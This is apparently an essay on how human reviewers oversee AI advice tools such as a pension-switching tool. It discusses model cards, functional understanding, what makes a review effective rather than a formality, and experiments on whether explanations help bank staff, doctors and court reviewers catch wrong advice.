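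With a language model, the reviewer can no longer tell which inputs matter. Suppose the firm gives the model the old fund's annual statement, which mentions the insurance on page three. The draft may discuss the insurance for one client and omit it for the next. It may even include a false assurance that the cover will continue. Unlike the decision tree, the language model had information about the insurance, and no document shows the reviewer whether that information affected the advice. The reasons in the draft may not be the real ones, so the reviewer has to read page three of the statement.

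A firm can recover some of the answers by limiting what the language model does. If ordinary software applies the threshold, screens the clients and holds the product list, and the language model only writes the letter, the rules are readable again. The model may still invent facts, but the reviewer can check a letter against a recommendation the software has already made much more easily than they can check a recommendation the model produced while writing the letter.

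The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other US bank regulators, covers the trained model and states that effective use depends on "a clear understanding of a model's limitations". It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which probably describes the $500 rule. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves their controls to each bank's own governance, so reviewers get the least help with the systems they have the fewest answers about. The three agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use these systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

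### What the documentation contains

A firm that buys a model depends heavily on the vendor's documents. The Federal Reserve accepts that a vendor may withhold code, data or methodology, but still considers it sound practice for the firm to understand the model's design, development data and performance.

The best-known format for such documents is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with one or two pages on what it is for, how well it works and for whom. Several headings correspond to a reviewer's questions: intended uses, out-of-scope uses, decision thresholds, and results for each relevant group. The cards would also include results for combinations of groups, since a model may work well for women and for older people but badly for older women.

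The section on out-of-scope uses may be the most valuable one for a reviewer. One example from Mitchell and colleagues is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (tokens are words or pieces of words). A card for the pension tool could include the line "not for use where the existing fund includes insurance", and a reviewer who had read it would have stopped the switch.

Actual cards are often less specific. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models that others can run themselves. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often relied on general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone had tested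 it or which failures they had seen. More popular models did not have fuller documentation.

Other counts are similar. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) sampled 100 cards and found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60% and anything on interpretability in about 20%, while over 90% covered technical matters such as the model's architecture. A keyword search in *Learning From the Best* (2026) found sections on intended use, limitations, risk or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) analysed about 97,500 automatically generated inventories of models and their components, and found that intended use and technical limitations were often missing or thin. The first two samples are small, and the figures probably overstate how informative the cards are, because a keyword can appear in a useless sentence.

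A reviewer would learn little about pension advice from even an excellent model card for a general language model, because the model's developer has never seen the firm's clients, product list or instructions. The firm has to write a second document about the tool it built with the model, and include error rates from its own files.

The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions covering the system's intended purpose, accuracy and limitations, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers*. The article's text, as published by activeMind.legal, also requires the provider to list known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. Providers must report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", so they have some room to leave out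 the figures a reviewer most needs.

US health regulation may go the other way. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposal from the federal office for health technology, would remove the "model card" requirements for software that supports clinical decisions. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. That complaint is reasonable, because model cards can't protect patients if clinicians don't read them. But without the requirement, clinicians who want to know where the software fails would depend on what the vendor chooses to disclose.

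### The case for functional understanding

The reviewer who caught the pension error had a functional understanding of the tool. Functional understanding of a system means being able to predict how its advice changes with the facts, and where it fails, without knowing how it is built. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, explains the term, which comes from psychology, with an example from Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld. Someone with a mechanistic understanding of an alarm clock knows that it beeps because a circuit has closed, while someone with a functional understanding knows that it beeps because its owner set it to go off at that time. Psychologists use the term mainly for understanding a thing's purpose, so a reviewer of advice needs somewhat more, including knowledge of the tool's limits.

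One argument for this standard is that it tests the ability a reviewer uses. Weld and Bansal call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing an input will change the output. They prefer this to the stricter test of whether a person can work out the output itself. A reviewer may be unable to reproduce an 86% score but still know that a smaller fee saving should lower it. The philosopher James Woodward's work on explanation supports a similar view, that people show understanding when they can answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Páez gives the example of a person who has heard that greenhouse gases warm the planet but has no idea what would happen if all human activity stopped. That person knows the cause of the warming without understanding it. A reviewer is in the same position if they can repeat "the tool compares fees"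 but can't say what it would advise a client with insurance.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports an argument by the philosopher of science Emily Sullivan that "link uncertainty" limits scientific understanding, while complexity and opacity in themselves do not. Link uncertainty is roughly a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing it is supposed to represent. Sullivan was writing about science, but her argument fits the pension tool well. The tool's rule was completely transparent, and the problem was whether lower fees would leave the client better off. Reading the code would have confirmed only that the program subtracted one fee from the other.

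Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a good record can justify relying on a model's predictions, and that a faithful explanation can correctly report what the model relies on. But even a perfect record and a perfect explanation don't show that the world works the way the model does. For that, scientists need outside evidence, such as an established theory or an experiment. A faithful explanation of the pension advice would correctly report that fees fall by $800, but the client would still lose $600. The reviewer caught the error by using outside evidence, the terms of the old fund.

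### The untested case

Páez thinks that to settle for functional understanding is to give up on explaining what a model does, "to embrace the black box" and to trust it like an oracle. The main worry is dataset shift, where a model is used on cases that differ from those used to build and test it. A person can form generalisations by changing inputs and watching the results, but these rest on "a very weak inductive base".

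Suppose a reviewer tests the pension tool on fifty invented clients, none with insurance, whose fee savings range from $100 to $3,000. The advice changes at $500 every time. The reviewer can now predict the advice for similar clients and has some reason to expect no surprises, but hasn't tested whether insurance changes the advice. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that people tend to generalise from explanations of single cases to unrelated ones, and may become overconfident.

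Knowing the mechanism might work better, because it can cover cases nobody has tried. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) argues that taking a system apart into understandable components can give general answers to "what if" questions. This is probably right where someone can take the system apart. But the paper describes this as a benefit for "technically proficient stakeholders", which excludes most people who sign off pension advice.

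The best reply to Páez is that knowing the tested range is part of knowing the risks. Páez quotes Mittelstadt and colleagues, who wrote that people using a simplified model of a complex system need to understand which cases the model gets right and where it fails. The same requirement makes sense for the system itself. A reviewer who knows that none of the fifty test clients had insurance also knows that the tests don't show how the system handles a client who has some. That reviewer takes the insured client's case out of the queue and works through it by hand. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in their framework for human oversight, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, where they write that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed. In one form of oversight they describe, a person takes over when a system reaches the limit of its competence.

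A reviewer can compare each client's file with a written description of the clients the tool was tested on. This works well for decision trees and for trained models with a modest number of inputs. A firm can record, for example, that it tested the tool on clients aged 30 to 60, with balances up to $400,000 and no insurance in the old fund. Someone still has to think of recording insurance. The list of inputs helps with this, because a reviewer who knows pensions can read it and notice what is missing.

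Language models are harder, since it isn't obvious how to describe the range of cases in which they are reliable. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, consider a doctor who asks a model about a perplexing case. A 95% score on a medical benchmark doesn't settle whether to trust the model's diagnosis in this case. The model's record on similar cases doesn't settle it either, because which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which the doctor is trying to find out.

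Queloz and Beckmann add that people tend to judge language models as they would judge a colleague. A colleague who can explain how insurance inside a pension works can usually also spot when a client is about to lose that insurance. They argue that it is risky to assume the same of a language model, because its answers come from many parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others. The model may explain the insurance rules flawlessly and still leave them out of its advice to the next client. So testing a model's explanations of pension law doesn't show whether its pension advice is reliable.

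Their own remedy is to look inside the model and find out whether sound mechanisms control the output. This work requires specialists, which may suit the division of labour that Gaube and colleagues describe, in which domain experts review difficult cases while developers study the system's behaviour over time. For the person signing off a case, functional understanding therefore justifies much less reliance on a language model than on a decision tree. The reviewer should know the model's typical failures, but should also check the facts and the conclusion more or less as if a stranger had written the draft. Experiments would have to show whether training can give people this knowledge.

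Páez also objects that we can't assign blame for a harmful decision from past accuracy alone, because we need to know why the model made that decision. In the pension case, a reviewer can find the cause from the rule and the list of inputs, so this objection doesn't show that they need the code. The objection is stronger against a firm that lets a language model decide and later can't explain to a client what went wrong.

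### The separate legal check

A tool can follow its rules exactly and still give unlawful advice. Anyone who provides personal advice in Australia must act in the client's best interests, give appropriate advice, warn the client if the advice is based on incomplete or inaccurate information, and put the client's interests ahead of their own. Meeting the program's $500 threshold does not satisfy any of these duties.

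The missing question about insurance raises at least two of these concerns. Advice that costs the client $600 a year looks inappropriate, and it rests on incomplete information. For a similar gap, ASIC suggests that a tool that doesn't consider mortgages should ask clients whether they want advice about repaying one, and turn away those who say yes. The pension tool could likewise ask about insurance and turn away clients who have it. ASIC also says it is more likely to scrutinise a tool that turns nobody away.

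The legal check can also give a different result from the check on the tool. Suppose the client already has ample cover through an employer and doesn't want the old fund's insurance. The $1,400 cost then disappears, and the switch may well be good advice, even though the tool didn't take the client's insurance needs into account. Or suppose the old fund has no insurance and the $800 saving is real, but the firm owns the new fund and knows of a comparable one that charges 0.5%. That fund would save the client another $400 a year. The tool has worked as designed, but the reviewer still has to ask whether the firm put its own interests first.

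Some legally relevant facts won't be in any rule sheet or model card. For example, a client with a serious heart condition may find that no insurer will sell them a replacement policy, which would make the $1,400 quote meaningless.

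## How a substantive review differs from a tick-box one

A reviewer may know the pension tool's $500 rule, the gap in its questionnaire and the law on best interests, and still approve every file without reading it. If the advice happens to be sound, the client gets the same signed statement whether or not the reviewer read the file. A substantive review differs from a token one in that the reviewer can detect wrong advice and change it. This difference is hard to observe when most files are good, because it lies in what the reviewer would have done with a bad one.

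### Taking part in a decision and overseeing it

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare people who work with AI systems to gates and switches. A person is a gate if the process can't produce a decision without them, and a switch if the decision goes ahead by default but they can stop or change it. An employee who must approve each statement of advice before it goes out is a gate. If the software sends the statement at five o'clock unless the employee stops it, the employee is a switch. When the employee is off sick, statements wait for approval in the first process but still go out in the second.

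Requiring someone to sign off an AI system's advice doesn't make that person an overseer. Baum and Laux use that word only for someone who is prepared to monitor the system, and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. A reviewer who must click "approve" before the advice goes out, and always does, has complete control over its release but gives the client no protection.

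One person can hold both roles, and in a small advice firm probably has to. Baum and Laux see a conflict in this, because the signer is supposed to watch an operation that includes the signer's own work. They suggest that someone with no part in the individual sign-offs should look for patterns across many files, or that the system should show reviewers where their decisions differ from an independent benchmark. They don't expect either measure to remove the conflict.

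They also worry about reviewers who have used a system for years. In their example, an intensive care clinician has absorbed an early-warning system's way of assessing risk and keeps thinking in its terms even when overriding it. A pension reviewer who has read ten thousand statements about fee savings may likewise come to think of a good switch as one that lowers fees.

### What a reviewer needs

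According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, effective oversight has four conditions, each necessary and together sufficient. The person must be able to change the outcome (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), control their own attention and actions (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions). We can test whether each condition is necessary by imagining the reviewer who caught the pension error without it.

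A reviewer without causal power may notice the lost insurance and click "reject", but the click only sends a note to a mailbox that nobody reads. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. They don't apply the term to an option merely because it is unattractive, so a reviewer who can stop the transfer has real power even if doing so means an unpleasant talk with the sales manager. How much power a reviewer needs depends on the purpose of the review. Someone who samples last month's files is too late to stop that advice, but can still get the rule changed for the next clients.

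A reviewer who could reject anything but didn't know what to look for would have to guess. If most advice is sound, guessing spoils more good advice than it corrects bad advice, so such a review is worse than none. Sterz and colleagues ask only that reviewers know enough to do the job, which need not include knowing the software. A pensions specialist who habitually checks every switch for insurance would have caught this error without knowing anything about the tool. That habit is less useful for catching errors no human colleague would make, such as a fee invented by a language model.

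A reviewer needs self-control even for desk work. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. A pension reviewer might have the same problem by the 110th file of the day. In practice, self-control is hard to separate from knowledge, because a tired reviewer fails by not taking in what the file contains. The distinction is still useful to a firm, since more training won't help someone who is too tired to use it.

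To have fitting intentions, a reviewer only needs to intend to catch errors, whatever the motive. Someone who dislikes the work and only wants a bonus for errors caught meets this condition, and may catch plenty of them. Problems arise when the reviewer wants something else. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to pick the strongest candidates and also guard against unfairness, and an adviser who earns a fee whenever a client switches funds would have a similar conflict. Sterz and colleagues also note that people in badly designed jobs may override outputs just to feel "needed". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts that designers may be unable to stop ill will, but suggests that a more satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

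The conditions also affect one another. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. These results describe how participants felt, and those without a choice may have known just as much as the others. Still, reviewers may take less interest in cases if their firm takes away their discretion.

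All four conditions therefore seem necessary for catching errors reliably, though anyone can catch one by luck. Asking whether they are sufficient is less useful, because the definitions partly answer that by requiring "sufficient" power and knowledge. Sterz and colleagues don't say how much is sufficient, and they defend the vagueness by arguing that a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. A firm can use the list to find out why a review fails, but ticking off the four conditions doesn't show that a review works.

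Gaube and colleagues, whose framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, judge oversight by its results, meaning whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They also break the conditions down into smaller questions about information and action. In the pension case, these become:

- Is the old fund's annual statement in the file?
- Will the reviewer notice the line about insurance?
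- Will the reviewer realise that the cover ends when the client leaves?
- May the reviewer reject the advice without someone else's permission?
- Can the reviewer get a price for replacement cover before the money moves?

The bad switch may go through if the answer to any of these questions is no. The last question is easy to overlook, because a correction can take too long to be useful even when the reviewer has full authority.

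Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on four cases, including one in hiring. Writing down who was responsible for what revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. A firm that splits its two roles between two people, as ASIC's guide allows, could easily face the same risk.

### When a review reduces errors

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer gathers evidence until there is enough to step in. A reviewer who acts on weaker evidence will usually catch more wrong advice, but will also change more advice that was fine, so the calculation has to include both effects.

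Let e be the share of advice that is wrong, d the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of sound advice that they wrongly change. The error rate after review is then

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the errors reviewers miss, and the second covers the errors they introduce. Without a review the error rate is e, so the review helps only if f is below ed/(1 − e). If 4% of advice is wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, f must be below 2.5%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 cases, of which 40 start out wrong.

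| Reviewer | Errors caught | Sound advice changed | Total overrides | Wrong advice after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Catches 60% of errors, wrongly changes 2% of sound advice | 24 | 19 | 43 | 35 |
| Catches 60% of errors, wrongly changes 5% of sound advice | 24 | 48 | 72 | 64 |
| Rejects 5% of files at random | 2 | 48 | 50 | 86 |

On these figures, clients are better off with a reviewer who never opens a file than with a diligent one who changes 5% of the sound advice. So a review can be substantive, in that it finds and changes errors, and still make the advice worse overall.

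Put more simply, review helps if more than half of all overrides are right. A firm can check this by asking an expert to re-examine the overridden files, without knowing the tool's error rate.

A more accurate tool makes the reviewer's job harder. The reviewer in the second row cut the errors from 40 to 35 with the old tool. If the firm upgraded to a tool that got only 10 cases in 1,000 wrong, the same reviewer would miss 4 of those errors and introduce about 20 new ones, raising the total from 10 to 24.

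*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people and AI together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance where the AI outperformed people and raised it where the AI didn't. The analysis also found losses in tasks that involved making a decision and gains in tasks that involved creating something. Signing off advice is a decision task. A reviewer may have evidence that the AI lacks, such as the old fund's terms, so the average result need not hold for every firm, but it does not support the assumption that a human check is harmless.

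The formula assumes that reviewers properly correct every error they catch and that every wrong change does harm. Neither assumption always holds. A reviewer might reject the pension switch but recommend a third fund that also lacks insurance, in which case catching the error achieved nothing. Replacing one suitable fund with another may harm nobody.

The formula also gives every error the same weight. If a missed error costs the client $5,000 and a wrong change costs $500, the limit on wrong changes rises tenfold, from 2.5% of sound advice to 25%. A cautious reviewer who looks harmful in the table could then do more good than harm. This may well be true in medicine, where a missed diagnosis can do far more harm than an unnecessary test.

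### How a firm can detect token review

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look supervised but leave the reviewer unable in practice to judge independently. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or any incentive to look closely. The term covers a conscientious reviewer with an impossible workload as well as a lazy one, because it describes the arrangement. Kasneci and Kasneci would detect it by measuring the time spent on each case, how often reviewers override or escalate, and how many deliberately planted errors they find.

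They warn that a firm whose reviewers approve most outputs unchanged may have a good model or a review that is only a formality. A calculation can sometimes show which. If 4% of outputs are wrong, the chance that 200 in a row were all sound is 0.96 to the power of 200, or about 0.03%. A reviewer who approved all 200 has almost certainly passed some bad advice, probably about eight pieces. Even a reviewer who catches only 60% of errors would approve all 200 less than 1% of the time.

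A run of 50 approvals is much weaker evidence, because about one such run in eight would contain no errors. The firm also needs an error rate from a source other than the reviewer, such as experts who check a random sample without seeing the reviewer's decisions. Finally, the calculation treats errors as independent. If the tool fails only on clients with insurance in their old funds, and the reviewer's 200 files included none of them, the reviewer may have been right to approve every file.

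Review time is useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too quick to be substantive. A reviewer who approves forty pages of medical notes in twenty seconds can't have read them, but one who takes twenty minutes may not have read them either.

A high override rate doesn't show on its own that a review is working, since the reviewers may have changed files that were sound. If they change 72 files in 1,000, and 40 were wrong to begin with, at least 36 of the changes must correct errors, or more files will be wrong after the review than before it. A firm that sets its reviewers a target for overrides will meet it without necessarily improving the advice.

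Seeded errors are a more direct test because they show what a reviewer does with a bad file. The firm takes old files, inserts a fault that experts agree on into each, and mixes the files into the ordinary queue. It removes them before they reach a client and counts how many the reviewers caught and corrected. It should also include files that experts have found sound, since the catch rate doesn't measure how much good advice the reviewers spoil.

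A test with 50 seeded errors gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 30 of them, the true rate probably lies between about 46% and 74%, with a 95% margin. For a tool that is wrong 4% of the time, the limit on wrong changes is then between about 1.9% and 3.1% of sound advice, so a firm whose reviewers wrongly change 2.5% can't tell whether its review helps. With 200 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the range would narrow to between 53% and 67%, but a small firm may need a year or more to run that many through its queue without reviewers noticing.

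Which errors a firm seeds matters at least as much as how many. If it seeds arithmetic slips, a reviewer who rebuilds every calculation in a spreadsheet will score very well, even though the same reviewer would have signed off the pension switch. It is better to seed faults that have reached clients before and report the catch rate for each type, although this still leaves out faults that nobody has thought of.

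People may also disagree about whether something is an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring tool whose provider expects the selection rate for any minority group to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. Picking one more woman would have made the rates equal, and the overseer or a supervisor will often still have to judge whether the difference is unfair. A firm can seed the pension error because the figures plainly show the client's loss, but it would struggle to seed a portfolio that is slightly too risky.

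### Ben Green's case against human-oversight rules

A firm that runs these tests may find that its reviewers catch very little. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that rules on human oversight let governments avoid finding this out. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed the official's discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" human input without defining it. None required governments to test, before using an algorithm, whether people could oversee it. Most of the research Green reviewed suggested that they couldn't, because people followed wrong outputs (d was too low) and often made things worse when they did override (f was too high).

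Green's more serious charge is that these rules legitimise bad systems. When people object that an algorithm makes mistakes or ignores important facts, the agency replies that a human makes the final decision. The objection then loses much of its force, even though the human can't correct the mistakes, so the agency keeps an algorithm it should have fixed or dropped. When something goes wrong, the person who was supposed to catch it gets the blame.

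Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that informs what help jobseekers get. When the public raised concerns, the service described it as only a "second opinion" subject to human review. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the human investigation, although the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

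The Detroit figure also shows a weakness in the error formula. At that rate, 960 of 1,000 matches would be wrong. A reviewer who caught 60% of the errors would remove 576 of them, which is a huge improvement by the formula's standard, but 384 people would still be under false suspicion. The formula compares a reviewed system with the same system unreviewed, when the sensible alternative may be to use a better system or none.

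Sterz and colleagues reply that human oversight should not be dismissed before we know what makes it effective. They read the evidence as mixed, and point to studies in which people did spot a system's errors. Green also mentions one of these, an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. It is therefore too strong to say, as a general rule, that people cannot oversee algorithms. Green doesn't quite say that either, and calls the scope for improvement "an open empirical question".

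Another possible reply draws on Baum and Laux's distinction. Much of what Green criticises is the gate, a person whom the rules place in the process without preparing them to correct it. On this view, the failures count against badly designed sign-offs but not against real oversight. This has some merit, but it could become an excuse. If people call oversight "real" only when it works, no failure can count against it. A firm that relies on this reply should say in advance what catch rate would change its mind.

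Green does not propose removing the human reviewers, but would require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and win public approval before using it. Experiments would supply the evidence, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would oversee the algorithm, and monitoring would continue after launch. Green therefore disagrees with Sterz and colleagues largely about the burden of proof, since Green would presume that oversight fails until tests show otherwise. That seems the right presumption for regulated advice, because a firm can so easily claim to have a human in the loop. An insurer has no city council to approve its claims model, but it can test its reviewers with seeded files before launch.

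Wilson and colleagues make a similar criticism of companies. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to mean language about humans in the loop that makes a system look safer than anyone has shown it to be. They advise readers who see the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

Part of Green's argument applies even if reviewers become very good, because perfect oversight of an unjust system would make the system harder to criticise. For example, a reviewer who catches every unsuitable recommendation from a tool that compares only the parent company's funds might make the tool look more respectable than it is. This is a good reason to ask whether the firm should use the tool at all, but not to stop checking the files. Gaube and colleagues partly address this problem by adding compliance staff who rank above the individual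 reviewer and can demand changes to the system. Those staff still work for the firm, whereas Green wants approval from outside.

Green would also hold reviewers less responsible for failing at a task that nobody could reasonably expect them to do. Sterz and colleagues' account supports this, because it makes power, knowledge and self-control conditions of moral responsibility. A reviewer who had four minutes and no access to the old fund's terms would not be morally responsible for missing the insurance, even though their name is on the sign-off. Sterz and colleagues caution that the law may define responsibility differently.

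## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

Green would require agencies to test whether people can oversee an algorithm before the agencies use it. Many designers hope for an easier safeguard, in which the system explains its advice and the reviewer notices when the explanation doesn't hold up. The explanation might be a list of the facts that counted most, some cited passages or a page of step-by-step reasoning. Researchers have tested such explanations on bank staff, doctors and members of the public, mostly with disappointing results.

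An explanation can improve decisions on average without helping people catch errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment on advice from a system that combines several kinds of data. People followed right advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% of the time with one. They corrected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. If such a system were right in 800 of 1,000 cases, explanations would lead people to accept about 38 more pieces of right advice and correct about 5 fewer pieces of wrong advice. Average accuracy would rise, but reviewers would be no better at catching errors, which is the purpose of a review. The results for wrong advice are therefore worth checking separately in each experiment.

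### Bank and personnel staff

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the summer of 2023, it recruited 1,411 bank and personnel staff in Italy and Germany whose work involves lending or hiring. Earlier that year, 528 members of the public had played the applicants. They did as many addition sums as they could in five minutes, to represent doing a job, and decided how much of a profitable loan to give back.

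The researchers then trained models to predict how well applicants had done. The "generic" model's inputs included gender and nationality. The "fair" model left them out and was somewhat less accurate. Each professional made twelve choices, each between two applicants, working alone, with the fair model or with the generic one, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well.

Participants could see the generic model's discrimination on the screen, which graded each characteristic and might show two plus signs beside a man's gender and two minus signs beside a woman's. The researchers also warned them that relying on this model could lead them to discriminate. Participants still followed it as readily as the fair model. Professionals who worked without a model somewhat favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic one.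 The generic model also shifted choices against Italians, and the fair model did not remove nationality bias.

Very little deference was enough to produce this result. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. A manager who judged staff by how often they overrode the algorithm, which was nearly half the time in such cases, would have missed the problem. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the participants as averse to the algorithm rather than biased towards it. The bias still affected the results because a small push in the same direction adds up over many decisions.

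Both groups with a model saw the grades, so the experiment can't show whether the explanation made any difference. It does show that people may follow a model's advice even when the explanation openly displays a fault. The staff also had a reason to go along, since most of them would have earned more by following either model every time. The 13 participants interviewed later said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model.

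Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, examined the role of money. Participants, 2,512 people recruited online according to Recruiting News Network, acted as loan officers and used an AI system's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to override the system when an explanation revealed that it penalised non-white or female borrowers. A summary of the study, also called *Preference for explainable AI*, gives the effect as 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies that the share who moved towards an equal split of loans rose from about 18% to about 26%.

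When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. This effect faded when the explanations looked purely financial, which suggests that people didn't want to know they were discriminating. An adviser who earns a fee on every pension switch has a similar reason not to click on "why this recommendation?". A firm that wants its reviewers to use explanations probably can't put the explanations behind a button and pay reviewers by the number of cases they complete.

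### Doctors and court files

Medical experiments are easier to score, because a diagnosis is usually right or wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Every case included a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without help. The others saw advice from GPT-4, a language model from 2023, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

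The radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over the group without help, 7.2 points over those given the diagnosis alone and 9.7 points over those given the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

Their figures support that conclusion only weakly. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time and the diagnosis alone 30.6%. Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 got 80% of the cases right when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The step-by-step format still did better after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. But its advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the cases where the advice was equally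 right or wrong in all three forms. That test also dropped many of the cases where help could have made the most difference, so it isn't conclusive.

The list of five diagnoses did the most harm. Radiologists followed its top suggestion 80% of the time when both the diagnosis and the reasons were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. Advice that compares three funds could likewise keep a reviewer from thinking of a fourth. The comparison between formats is rough, though, because the model made errors on different cases in each format.

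Citations seem to be a better form of explanation because a reviewer can read the source. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested them on 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

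The table shows what the doctors did when either they or the model had the right answer, but not both.

| | Doctor thought a citation supported the model | Doctor thought none did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors nearly always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it. When a passage seemed to support the wrong answer, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues write that a citation that is on topic but doesn't establish the claim "manufactures an appearance of verifiability".

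Deferring to supported answers was reasonable. In the first column the model was right in 121 of 144 cases, so a doctor who always deferred to a supported answer would have gained far more than they lost. But the same habit lets the remaining errors through. The numbers are small, and nobody randomly assigned good and bad citations. Wrong answers may look well supported mainly on hard questions, where doctors would have wavered anyway. No group saw the answers without citations, so the overall gain could have come from the advice itself or from a second look at the question.

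Intensive-care doctors did much better in a simulated ward in London. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors treated six patients with sepsis, played by a mannequin. Each doctor chose drug doses, then saw the AI's recommendation on a screen with four kinds of explanation. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous ones, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion.

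The explanations probably did little to help the doctors catch the unsafe advice. Eye-tracking glasses worked for 19 of the doctors. They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (about 960 times, compared with 700 when it was safe), but they paid no extra attention to the explanations. They also didn't look back at the patient's chart significantly more. They had already examined the patient and decided on a dose, and the unsafe doses were extreme, so they could see the problem without help.

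The doctors also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations. At that rate and a catch rate of 83%, the earlier formula implies that review reduces wrong decisions only if more than about 26% of the advice is unsafe. This threshold is too high, because doctors with the same information chose widely different doses, so many of those rejections may have done no harm.

The most encouraging trial comes from law. A court may give a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had given one. In 4% of them, major defects should have prevented any judgment. Another 10% had inconsistencies that called for a smaller award, and 32% needed amendment. The researchers then built an assistant that checks a case against each legal requirement and supports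 its recommendation with quotations and tables from the original filings.

People who used it reviewed the average requirement 25.9% faster than people without it. On requirements that called for a long search through documents, they made up to 62% fewer errors and took up to 34% less time, though these were the best results rather than typical ones. The comparison was with no assistance, so the figures combine the effects of the recommendation and the quotations.

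### Showing people the rule

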